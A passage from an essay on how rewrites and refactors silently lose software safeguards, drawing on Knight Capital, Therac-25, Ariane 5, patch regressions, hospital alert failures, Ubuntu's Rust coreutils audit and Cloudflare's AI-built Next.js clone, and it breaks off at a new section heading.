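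- A technician installed the new code in stages, beginning on 27 July, and missed one of the eight servers.

From 2005 until the launch, Power Peg was harmless only because nothing switched it on. As with Ariane 4's flight path, nobody had designed this as a safeguard. The programmers who reused its flag in 2012 probably saw the flag as a spare setting, since Power Peg had been unused for nine years and they intended to delete the Power Peg code.

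The programme started on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges no matter how many shares it had already traded. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million.

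Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

Once trading began, the technology team tried to find the problem while the router was still sending orders. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working and went back to the earlier version, which is normally a cautious step. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, and in the earlier code that flag started Power Peg, so the fault spread to those seven servers.

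Knight also had information and limits that could have contained the damage, but nothing connected them to the router. Another part of its systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits.

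### Should they have tested more?

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by a web-operations engineer, objects to statements like "the engineers should have tested more", which people often make after such accidents. It argues that these statements describe something that didn't happen, so they can't explain why people did what they did. It says that the SEC's order shows which rules Knight broke but should not be treated as an explanation of the accident. It also asks readers whether they would have thought Knight any more careful if it had lost only $1,000.

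The SEC's order can fairly be criticized for never explaining why leaving Power Peg on the servers seemed sensible. The Ariane report is better because it gives the reasons for the designers' choice, which were the workload target and the wish to keep the software the same. Asking whether a test would have prevented an accident is still useful if we also ask which test, and whether anyone had a reason to run it.

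More of the same testing would probably not have been enough for the Therac-25. AECL said it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained to users that it meant 2,700 hours of use. It seems to have done little testing of the software separately from the machine, and more would have been worthwhile. But the fault triggered by fast typing was very hard to find. The day after the second Tyler accident, an AECL engineer who knew what the operator had seen still couldn't reproduce the error. AECL reproduced it only after the hospital's physicist, who had needed practice to do it himself, explained that the typing had to be fast.

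Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error of this kind, and that designers must therefore prevent a failure from becoming a catastrophe. AECL could have tested for this protection without knowing about any particular fault, by putting the turntable in the wrong position, commanding the beam to fire, and checking whether anything other than the software stopped it.

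Ariane 5 provides the strongest case for testing. The Board says that a ground test using simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault, and later simulations with the real flight data reproduced it. Jézéquel and Meyer ask whether this was a testing error and answer "Not really", since nobody can test everything. But this test only had to simulate the normal conditions of the planned flight.

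The unit passed environmental tests that were tougher than Ariane 5 required, so lack of effort does not explain why nobody ran this test. In 1992 the project decided to use a simulated unit instead of the real one in the full flight tests, partly because the real one would already have passed its own tests. But the partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so those tests did not cover the new flight path, and many more tests against the same specification could still have missed the fault.

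Jézéquel and Meyer argue that programmers should have written the limit on horizontal bias into the code, as a condition that anyone reusing it must meet. They say the limit was documented, but in an obscure place. They concede that Ariane's engineers would probably have turned off automatic checking of such conditions in flight to save computing time. The main benefit would have come from reviewers seeing the condition and comparing it with the new rocket. This would have complemented the Board's test by giving someone a reason to ask for such a test.

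Retesting Knight's Power Peg function in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, as the SEC says, but by then Knight had not used the function for two years. A programmer who remembered it well enough to test it would have done better to delete it. More testing of the new code in 2012 would not have helped, because that code worked. The SEC suggests that a second person could have checked the installation, which would have been quick and would probably have caught the missed server.

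AECL and Knight also had earlier incidents that they treated too narrowly. AECL redesigned a switch after Hamilton. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask more broadly what would stop any of its systems from sending mistaken orders.

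After each accident, investigators or regulators called for protection that would work even if the software contained unknown faults. The Food and Drug Administration insisted on hardware interlocks for the Therac-25's turntable. The Ariane Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped Power Peg even if everyone at Knight had forgotten about that code.

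Such protection can look unnecessary after a few years without incident. Leveson and Turner recommend that designers record the reasons for their decisions so that later engineers don't undo them by accident. These records would have helped most on Ariane, where the Board found no direct justification in the code for leaving three variables unprotected. They would have helped AECL less, because it knew what interlocks were for and believed that software could do the same job. Before it built a machine without the old interlocks, AECL needed to find out what they had been preventing. That question belongs in the formal reviews known as management of change.

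## How common are such losses, and why does nobody notice them?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often rewriting or refactoring software removes a safeguard. Researchers have counted related problems, mostly flaws that developers failed to fix properly the first time, and these counts give some idea of the scale.

### Flaws that attackers exploited

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. In Google's annual review of known cases, *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 (25%) were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. For some of them, attackers only had to change a line or two of an older attack.

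Stone blames incomplete patches, such as those for Internet Explorer. One of the browser's components sometimes failed to track memory that a web page was still using. Within about two years, the same attacker used the same method to exploit four of these flaws. Microsoft's patch for the second didn't stop the attack that had prompted it. The problem had never been properly fixed, so no later change had undone a good fix.

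The share of variants then rose. By mid-June 2022, Stone (2022) had counted at least nine variants among that year's first 18 zero-days. Security Affairs quotes Stone as saying that at least half of the 18 "could have been prevented with more comprehensive patching and regression tests". For the whole year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or about 41%. Patches may have become less thorough, but Google notes that defenders may also have got better at recognising variants or catching attacks that use them, or that attackers may be using more of them. Google thinks the cause is probably a mixture of these.

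Google's list for 2022 is the closest thing to a count of undone fixes. It links each of the 17 variants to an earlier flaw or fix, and it records that the patch had regressed in two cases, the Safari flaw from 2013 and a Windows flaw known as PetitPotam. This agrees with Stone, who treats Safari as an exception and says most of the variants Project Zero has discussed came from incomplete patches.

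Two out of 41 is about 5%, but that isn't the share of fixes that later changes undo. Google started from successful attacks, so its list leaves out the fixes that survived and any that developers undid without anyone catching an attacker using the result. Two cases are also too few for a reliable percentage, and the yearly totals are never large. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days for 2025.

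### Fixes that needed a second attempt

Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 catalogued vulnerabilities with public open-source patches, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. They sorted these by hand and found that about half were harmless cases in which developers had applied the same repair to several versions or projects. But in 641 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug.

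The 641 incomplete fixes are about 2.6% of all the vulnerabilities in the collection. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a much higher estimate of 12%, from a 2017 study by Frank Li and Vern Paxson. If many catalogue entries omit later corrections, 2.6% is too low, which may explain part of the gap. Qi and colleagues found hundreds of entries that do list later corrections, so Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that entries never do.

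Liu and colleagues searched 17 bug trackers and databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect" and found 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel. Developers had missed part of the original flaw in 11 of these, and in the other 15 they had repaired it wrongly or introduced a new flaw. Most were discovered within 50 to 200 days. The slowest took 1,564 days, because a programmer had cleared the same field twice and not the one next to it.

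Neither method would have found the OpenSSH regression. Qi and colleagues grouped patches by CVE number, and the OpenSSH flaw got one number in 2006 and another in 2024, so its two repairs look like single fixes to separate flaws. A search for "incomplete" would also miss it, because the 2006 fix was complete until someone removed part of it. To measure how often fixes are lost, researchers would have to track many good fixes through every later change to the code. Stone did this for one flaw in Safari, and it took some investigation.

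Liu and colleagues found a safeguard that nobody carried over. In 2017, Linux developers fixed a memory flaw on twelve processor architectures. The next year they added support for another, called NDS32, by reusing existing code, but they left out the fix, so NDS32 had the flaw from the start. Liu and colleagues found it by looking for fixes that developers had repeated across many similar files, then checking by hand for files the developers had missed.

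*Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (Ruohonen and Alami, 2024) cites a much larger number from earlier work, in which as many as half of all Linux kernel bugs were regressions. These are mostly ordinary faults, where something that used to work has stopped working, and they occur most often in device drivers. Ruohonen and Alami studied 936 such regressions from 2021 to 2024 and found that developers fixed them, on average, less than a month after the first report. People usually report hardware that stops working, but OpenSSH's users had little reason to complain about its regression, which lasted for years.

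### The Mozilla study

The best evidence on how developers introduce vulnerabilities while repairing something else comes from Mozilla, whose bug tracker has a field for the earlier change that caused a problem. Braz and colleagues found 187 cases with this field filled in among 6,667 public security reports. These figures don't give a rate, because Mozilla only added the field in 2018. They looked most closely at the 78 cases that came from bug fixes, but some or even most of these may be new mistakes rather than old flaws returning.

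The median bug report for these fixes had 17 comments from 10 people, yet hardly any of the discussions touched on security. Of the 72 fixes, 34 reorganised code, for example by moving a function to another module or removing duplicate code. This looks like the pattern in Safari, where a clean-up removed a protection that seemed to have no purpose.

However, Braz and colleagues looked only at fixes that had gone wrong, so they could not tell whether harmless fixes follow the same patterns. If about half of all Mozilla's bug fixes reorganise code, then reorganising it is no riskier than any other kind of repair. Commenters may also discuss security just as rarely when a fix is harmless.

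They also recorded how each vulnerability came to light:

| How it came to light | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| A user reported it | 30 |
| A tool that watches the program as it runs | 24 |
| Crashes during use | 15 |
| A check in the code that stops the program when an assumption fails | 10 |

(These add up to 79, one more than the number of vulnerabilities, and the paper also gives both totals.)

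Users were the largest source, but they didn't necessarily find the problems while browsing. In the paper's example, a user experimented with making the program move its data in memory more often, which exposed a flaw that a bug fix had introduced seven years earlier.

The tools found about 30%. Braz and colleagues report that developers at Mozilla assumed tools would catch most such mistakes, which seems overconfident. Four of the five interviewees praised fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs), but two said that Mozilla runs it periodically, not for every bug fix. One security engineer said that the security team worries less about bug fixes than about new features, because junior developers get security training. Two interviewees said Mozilla had no guidelines for avoiding these regressions. Five volunteers from one organisation can't show how common such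 views are elsewhere.

Mozilla dealt with the vulnerabilities quickly once it knew about them. The median report was open for 11 days.

### Hospital alerts that stopped

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence on how long a lost safeguard can go unnoticed. Hospital record systems show doctors alerts, such as a reminder that a patient needs a test. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts should have appeared from the periods when each one worked.

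| Alert | What went wrong | Effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | the drug's code number changed | about 9,800 alerts missing | November 2009 to February 2013 | by chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | someone edited the rule, apparently by mistake | about 177,000 missing | 850 days | researchers saw a gap in a graph |
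| Reminders of many kinds | an upgrade included a code clean-up | about 859,000 extra | a few days | many users complained immediately |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | a drug database failed after a restart | about 70,000 extra | 19 days | users complained almost immediately |

Amiodarone is a heart drug that can harm the thyroid, so the hospital wanted patients tested every year. The alert's rule looked for the drug under code 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients weren't due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. The error therefore had no visible effect for the first year, and then the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 one of the researchers tried to show the alert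 to an outside group, and it didn't appear. The hospital fixed the alert the next day.

This safety regression happened without any change to the safeguard's code, so a reviewer who checked every edit to the alert rules would have found nothing wrong.

The lead alert failed because its rule had gained two extra conditions, for the patient's sex and smoking status. Both were blank, and the system treated a blank condition as false, so the alert could never appear. A later edit removed the conditions, and the alert started working again in 2011. The staff's change log recorded neither edit. The researchers discovered the failure after it had ended, when they graphed all 201 active alerts. They had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

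The counts are of alerts, and probably far fewer patients were affected, because the same alert can appear many times for one child. Staff using the same record system complained within days when it showed too many alerts, but two alerts failed to appear for more than two years and nobody reported it. Four cases are not many, but carelessness among staff doesn't easily explain the difference.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computing. Of these, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Software upgrades had contributed to malfunctions at 18 of the hospitals, and changes to codes or data fields had also contributed at 18. Twenty-four officers said they had found problems through reports from users, and only nine through ongoing testing. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their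 hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people who had had trouble may have been more likely to answer. But the survey may also have missed many silent failures, because most hospitals relied on users to report problems, and users seldom report a missing alert. A follow-up study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found similar problems across organisations, including when hospitals moved their alert rules from one computing environment to another.

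### Ordinary use looks the same

Most users never do what a safeguard is there to stop, so random testing is very poor at showing that the safeguard has been removed.

Take the download service whose new version no longer refused requests for files outside the public folder. Suppose that one ordinary request in a million needs that check, and that the team tests the new version with 2,000 requests picked at random. Each request has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of not needing the check. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 does need it is therefore:

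```
1 - (999,999 / 1,000,000)^2,000 = about 0.002, or 0.2%
```

A larger test helps, but only slowly:

| Random requests tested | Chance of including one that needs the check |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A tester who knows about the danger can write the request that triggers it, without having to find it by chance. An attacker can do the same, so the one-in-a-million figure doesn't measure how safe the service is.

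The calculation also overstates the testers' chances of noticing the missing check, because it counts a success as soon as the test includes a request that needs it. Without the check, the service sends the file and logs a normal download, so someone still has to know that it should have refused. If the service gets a million requests a day after its release, about one a day will need the missing check, and each of those will also be logged as a normal download.

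Most test collections aren't random samples. If a team writes its tests from a list of features, the chance of including a dangerous request could be zero no matter how many it writes. Safari's tests, for example, never included the dangerous sequence of events.

### Big changes and missing reasons

The two commits that undid Safari's fix were very large. Nearly every edit in a refactoring is supposed to leave the program's behavior unchanged, so a reviewer has to find the one exception among hundreds of edits. At Mozilla, ten of the 72 fixes that introduced vulnerabilities were large or complex. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the OpenSSH commit was fairly small.

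People also expect less trouble from clean-ups, which may matter as much. The Boston hospital considered its upgrade low-risk. The upgrade included a clean-up meant to stop two parts of the program from using the same variable names, without affecting the alerts. Instead, the system recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The hospital was lucky that the mistake produced absurd alerts, because a similar mistake that suppressed alerts might have lasted as long as the lead failure did.

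Reviewers may also be unable to find out why a line of code is there. Mozilla hides everything about a serious security report except its number until it has released a fix and most users have had time to install it, which usually takes about six months. It also asks contributors not to link public reports to the hidden one if the link would reveal anything about it. While the report is hidden, a programmer without access to it can't look up why the fix added a line.

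There are good reasons for the secrecy. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux flaw whose incomplete first patch was public for 18 days before the developers corrected it, which could have given attackers a clue. But the reason for a fix can stay hidden if nobody records it later. In one of Stone's examples from 2020, Firefox's developers fixed a memory flaw in December 2019 but didn't add a comment explaining the fix until March 2020, perhaps on purpose. Anyone tidying that code in between would have had no comment to tell them why the fix was there.

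Sometimes nobody labels a fix as a security fix. Google describes two flaws that Linux developers had fixed without assigning CVE numbers, as was their normal practice. The fixes stayed in Linux, but nobody had identified them as security fixes that Android, which is built on Linux, also needed. Nobody carried them over to Android, and attackers exploited both flaws there.

### Something else covers for the loss

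A second layer of protection can hide the failure of the first. The Therac-20's fuses hid a software fault that later killed patients treated with the Therac-25. In Safari, one remaining protection hid the loss of another for two months. Having several layers is still a good idea, but developers who rely on accidents to detect a failed layer won't find out until every layer has failed.

A loss can also be hidden by accident when the safeguard still works in some cases. In Boston, the thyroid alert still appeared for patients with the old drug code, so doctors had no reason to think it was broken. Lead alerts also kept working for children aged one, three and four, so staff could easily have missed that the alerts for one age group had stopped.

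Memory errors often go unnoticed by luck. A program that uses memory it has already freed may run normally for years because the old contents are often still there. A Mozilla security engineer told Braz and colleagues that when the company began using a tool that detects this error, it found "a ton of longstanding use after free bugs" that hadn't necessarily caused crashes or other symptoms.

### A dead alarm looks like a quiet one

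A doctor who sees no lead reminder can reasonably assume that the child has already had the test. The same silence would follow if the alert were broken. Wright and colleagues found that users tend to report alerts that are wrong and are less likely to report ones that are missing. Reports don't always reach the right people either. The researchers were surprised to learn that users often knew about malfunctions while the hospital's software developers and safety leaders mostly did not. (Knight Capital had the reverse problem, since its system sent warnings by email and staff didn't read them.)

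The loss can even look like good news. If the download service used to record a few refused requests each week and records none after the rewrite, a manager might conclude that attackers have lost interest.

Counting how often an alarm goes off can help reveal its loss if it normally goes off often. The lead alert should have appeared about 208 times a day, so a single weekday without one would have been enough to raise suspicion if anyone had been looking at the numbers. A missing alarm is much harder to detect this way if it rarely goes off. An alarm that goes off at random about once every 100 days has a 74% chance of staying silent for any given 30 days, even when it works perfectly. That chance falls to 5% only for a silence of about 300 days. A safeguard against something that happens once in ten years could be missing for decades before its silence was good evidence of a problem, so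 the only practical way to check it is to set it off on purpose.

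## Does rewriting a program from scratch bring its old flaws back?

A team that can lose a safeguard while editing a program can probably lose many more by discarding the program and starting over. *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his site Joel on Software, is the classic warning against rewrites. Its example is Netscape, which rewrote its browser from scratch and went almost three years without a major release.

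Much of the essay is about that delay, an argument that is weaker now that AI can write much of the code, as it did for Cloudflare's web framework vinext. The part relevant to safeguards is about what old code contains. Spolsky describes a simple function that has grown to two pages of odd extra lines, and says "those are bug fixes". One handles a computer that is short of memory, and another handles a user who pulls out a floppy disk too early. Each problem took weeks of real use to find, even if the fix was only a couple of characters long. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, says this knowledge is in the old code and "recorded nowhere else". A team that starts again will therefore repeat most of the old mistakes.

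The case for rewriting a program from scratch is that the new version can rule out some kinds of flaws. In C, the language of much older system software, programmers must make sure that a program never uses memory it has freed or writes past the end of its allotted space. Rust, a newer language, prevents both in ordinary code. A rewrite in Rust therefore removes such flaws even if nobody has found them, which a regression test can't do.

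Spolsky is also too generous when he says of old code that "there's nothing wrong with it". The GNU core utilities, a set of basic commands written in C, are about 40 years old. According to their change log, GNU fixed a flaw in 2025 that had let the `od` command write past the end of its memory since "the beginning". GNU also fixed an overflow in `unexpand` that November, then introduced a different one in the same command the following April.

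### Ubuntu's new commands

Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux made by Canonical, has tested both arguments. It long used GNU's commands, such as `cp` for copying files and `rm` for deleting them. In release 25.10, from October 2025, it switched to uutils, a separate project that rewrote the commands in Rust and aims for complete compatibility with GNU.

According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, an internal review raised "serious concerns", so Canonical hired the security firm Zellic to audit the new commands before the next long-term release, 26.04. The audit began in December 2025, when users of 25.10 already had the new commands. The first round covered the most sensitive commands and produced 73 findings. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that Zellic rated 7 of them critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low. A second round added 40 findings, and 44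 of the 113 flaws received CVE numbers.

None of them was a memory error of the kind Rust is meant to prevent, according to *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by the Rust consultancy corrode. It adds that the auditors found no such errors, which doesn't prove there are none.

*uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reproduces all 44 CVE descriptions. Ten concern check-then-use races, in which something changes between a program's check and its next action. Fourteen contrast the Rust command with GNU's, usually because a script could rely on GNU's behavior. For example, GNU's `kill -1` reports an error because the user hasn't specified which program to signal, but the Rust version treated it as a command to end every program the user could reach.

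Five of the flaws, some of which are also among the fourteen, come from the way Rust handles text. Rust's standard text type accepts only valid Unicode, but a Linux file name can contain almost any bytes. The Rust `sort` crashed on some legitimate file names, and `comm`, which compares two files, silently altered data. C programs usually pass the bytes along unchanged, so these mistakes are easier to make in Rust.

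Canonical said developers had resolved the vast majority of the issues. Funk, who works on GNU's version and acknowledges possible bias, found three of the flaws in a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04. In May 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35360* (2026) still listed that release as vulnerable to a race in `touch`, a command that creates empty files.

### A check-then-use flaw, step by step

Suppose an administrator's script uses `cp` to copy files out of a folder where an ordinary user can add and delete things. The copies go to another folder that the user can read. The script tells `cp` not to follow symbolic links, which are files that only point to other files. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35359* (2026) describes how the Rust version could fail:

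1. `cp` asks the operating system whether `report.txt` is a symbolic link. It is an ordinary file, so `cp` goes ahead.
2. The user deletes `report.txt` and puts a symbolic link in its place, with the same name, pointing to `/etc/shadow`. Linux keeps scrambled passwords in that file, and ordinary users can't read it.
3. `cp` opens `report.txt`. The operating system looks up the name again, follows the link, and opens `/etc/shadow`, because the script runs with the administrator's powers.
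4. `cp` copies the password file to the folder that the user can read.

The user has to make the swap in the short gap between steps 1 and 3, but can try again every time the script runs.

Rust doesn't prevent this, because `cp` never misuses its own memory. The compiler can stop two parts of one program from changing the same data at once, but here a different program changed a file, and the compiler has no control over that. `cp` can fix this by opening the file once, refusing links, and then doing everything through the open file, so that swapping the name afterwards has no effect.

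corrode thinks this mistake is in some ways easier to make in Rust than in C. The most convenient file functions in Rust's standard library take a name and look it up afresh each time, while C programmers more naturally work with a file they have already opened. Races like this one were the reason Canonical kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` (which moves files) and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04.

### Had GNU already fixed these flaws?

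Spolsky's argument predicts that the flaws in a rewrite will be ones the old program once had. GNU's records support this for some of the flaws:

| Command | Flaw in the Rust version | What the records show about GNU's version |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` | `rm -rf ./` empties the current folder | began refusing such names in 2006 |
| `mkfifo` | sets permissions by name after creating a file | had the same race in 2005; later fixed |
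| `dd` | hides a failure to shorten a file | had a closely related fault, fixed in February 2026 |
| `mv` | deletes the old file before creating its replacement | closed a similar gap in 2006, but only for moving links |
| `nohup` | other users can read the saved output | changed the permissions in 2005; earlier exposure not shown |
| `cp` | the race described above | no earlier case shown |
| `chroot` | looks up a user's name too late | no earlier case shown |
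| `kill` | misreads `-1` | no earlier case shown |

The clearest example is `rm`. In September 2006 GNU announced that the command would reject any name ending in `./` or `../`. The Rust version refused to delete `.`, the current folder, but accepted `./`, which means the same thing. Given `./`, it deleted the folder's contents and printed "Invalid input". Its developers evidently knew of the safeguard but reproduced only part of it.

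The `mkfifo` command creates a special file through which two programs can exchange data. Ghory (2005), in *GNU Core Utilities race condition file-permissions vulnerability*, reported that GNU's version created the file first and changed its permissions afterwards. An attacker could replace the file with a link to another file between the two steps, and the command would then change the other file's permissions.

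GNU's developers did not fix the race right away. In *Re: Bug#304556*, Eggert (2005) replied that the same attack would work on almost any program run in a folder open to attackers. In August 2006, Eggert closed GNU's own report as "Wont Fix" because the proposed patch looked unsafe. But Ubuntu's *CVE-2005-1039* (2005) records that Ubuntu fixed the race in its own copy of GNU's package, starting with the October 2006 release. Debian's *CVE-2005-1039* also lists later GNU versions as fixed, though it classes the problem as minor.

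Funk compared the two versions in 2026 and found that GNU's `mkfifo` created the file with the right permissions from the start and refused to follow a symbolic link, while the Rust version did neither. Ubuntu had therefore brought back a race condition that it had fixed nearly two decades earlier.

Version 9.1 of GNU's original `dd`, which copies raw data, introduced a fault that made the program carry on writing after it failed to shorten the destination file. Version 9.10 fixed it. The Rust version hid the same kind of failure, so a backup script could report success after a faulty copy. The evidence on `nohup`, which keeps a program running after its user logs out, is weaker. In 2005, GNU stopped the user's default permissions from affecting the file where `nohup` saves the output, but the change log doesn't record whether other users could read that file before.

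corrode calls the `chroot` flaw the worst in the audit. This command confines a program to one folder. The Rust version entered the folder and then looked up which user the program should run as, while it still had the administrator's powers. The lookup could load code from inside the folder, so an attacker who had planted a file there could take over the machine. GNU's version does the lookup first. It isn't clear whether GNU's developers learned this from a mistake or got the order right from the start.

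The cases above show that rewrites can bring old flaws back, but finding out how many of the 44 flaws are old ones would require comparing them all with GNU's full history. Landley's "recorded nowhere else" is too pessimistic, at least for `rm`, since the rule about `./` had been in a public change log for almost twenty years. A new team could have turned that log into a checklist.

Strictly speaking, the uutils developers failed to carry over GNU's safeguards rather than removing them, since the Rust code never had them. But for anyone who lost a protection by upgrading Ubuntu, the result was still a safety regression.

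### The sudo replacement

Ubuntu also adopted sudo-rs, a Rust version of `sudo`, the command that lets an approved user act as the administrator. Two advisories for sudo-rs appeared in November 2025, and neither appears to involve an old flaw returning.

In the first, a user who began typing a password and then waited too long would see the typed characters on the screen. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64170* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 3.8 out of 10. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.7 onwards, and CIRCL's *GHSA-c978-wq47-pvvw* (2025) notes that 0.2.7 added the time limit. The developers seem to have made a new mistake while adding that feature.

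The second flaw concerns the short period after a login when `sudo` doesn't ask for the password again. Administrators can require users to enter the password of the account they want to act as instead of their own. With that setting on, sudo-rs recorded the wrong account as having logged in, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-64517*. A later command could then skip a password check that the rules required. Version 0.2.5 introduced this flaw, and version 0.2.10 fixed both flaws. The advisories don't show that the original `sudo` ever had either one.

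### Google's results on Android

The best evidence for Rust comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, from above 70% in 2019. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share dropped not only because other flaws became more common.

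Google had also found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. People have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, and a rate based on one case is unreliable, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Even ten flaws in the Rust code would make only 2 per million lines, 1/500 of the rate in the older code.

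The figures are weak evidence about what happens to safeguards in a rewrite, because Google mostly used Rust for new code and left the old code in place. They also cover only memory errors. Google reports that it withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, which suggests that Rust code has fewer faults in general. But a team withdraws a change when somebody notices a problem, and people seldom notice a missing safeguard.

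A rewrite in Rust can be expected to remove memory errors, but it tends to bring back flaws involving files, permissions and other programs, where the right behaviour depends on rules that the compiler doesn't check.

### Replacing a program piece by piece

Spolsky's alternative was to improve the old code one part at a time, which Landley says is how Linux kernel developers work. Fixes can still be lost this way, as they were in Safari and OpenSSH, but the change history of each program let investigators find the edit responsible. When a program is rewritten from scratch, no earlier version of the new code contains the safeguard.

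Ubuntu chose a middle course. Each command was rewritten from scratch, but Canonical could switch to the new commands one at a time. In the setup described in Ubuntu's *Migration to rust-coreutils in 25.10*, a command's name is a link to whichever version Canonical prefers, so Canonical could keep GNU's `cp` while using the Rust `ls`. Running both versions on the same input would have exposed many of the differences between them.

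Canonical used this freedom again while preparing the next release. In May 2026, it turned on all the Rust commands to find the remaining faults (Johnsson 2026, *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider*). The Rust `cp` then broke the process that builds Ubuntu's installation images, because it could fail to copy the contents of folders when a script combined certain options (Linuxiac, *Ubuntu Reverts Rust cp After It Breaks Live Image Builds*). Canonical went back to GNU's `cp` and proposed a fix to uutils. By September, uutils had also fixed the races (Holwerda 2026, *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*), and 26.10 came out in October with Rust versions throughout.

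Being able to switch back to the old commands helped when a fault stopped a build. It helped users of Ubuntu 25.10 less, because they had the flawed commands for months before the audit showed which ones to switch back. Canonical had released the new commands partly to get more real-world testing, but an audit before the first release would have been more useful.

Google avoids most of this risk by leaving most old code in place, where it keeps its fixes. Google has replaced some old code, including the parts of its Chromium browser that read PNG images and web fonts. These were probably good choices, because that code reads data from strangers, which makes memory errors especially dangerous, and it has little to do with file permissions or other users. `cp` and `rm` are nearly the opposite, so a team should read the old program's change log for every safeguard it added before rewriting commands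 like these.

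## What happens to safeguards when AI rewrites the code?

Spolsky warned against rewrites partly because they take so long, but with AI they can now be much faster. In February 2026, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, in about a week for about $1,100. Cloudflare named the copy vinext and wants sites written for Next.js to run on it unchanged.

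In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes giving the AI a task, such as copying one of Next.js's functions, and having it write the code and tests. If the tests passed, the code went into the product, and if they failed, the AI read the errors and tried again. The project soon had more than 2,000 tests, including some taken from Next.js's own collection. AI agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs by themselves, also reviewed the changes. Cloudflare called the resulting product, vinext, experimental, but one customer was already using it for a public beta site.

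This was much like rewriting the download service from a list of features, except that the list was a large collection of tests. Any Next.js behavior that the tests didn't cover was easy to leave out.

### The missing cache rule

Web frameworks keep copies of recent responses in a cache so that they don't have to fetch the same data repeatedly. Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, showed how vinext's cache could give one user's data to another. Suppose that a site fetches each user's profile from an internal service, and its programmer has told the framework to keep responses for 60 seconds:

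1. Alice opens her profile. The site asks the internal service for it and includes Alice's proof of login in a part of the request called the Authorization header.
2. vinext stores the response under a label made from the request's address, method and body. The label leaves out the headers.
3. Bob opens his own profile a few seconds later. Only the Authorization header differs from Alice's request, so vinext makes the same label.
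4. vinext finds a stored response under that label and sends Bob Alice's profile.

Visitors who hadn't logged in could get Alice's profile too. Next.js prevents this by keeping a response out of the shared cache if the request contains an Authorization header or a cookie (another common way to prove a login).

Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that this rule is in neither Next.js's documentation nor its tests, and that it "evolved from production incidents". That explanation is plausible, but they don't name any incident. Some users did know about the rule. In the help forum thread *How to make Nextjs/Vercel cache 'fetch' results based only on URL?*, the user Chinese perch asked about caching with a login token that changes every hour. Another user answered that a request with an Authorization header skips the cache automatically.

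The rule was also in Next.js's public source code. Faulkner sometimes saw the AI read that code to work out the cause of a bug. But nothing prompted it to look up the cache rule, because only a test with two users with different logins would show that the rule was missing.

### Login checks that did not run

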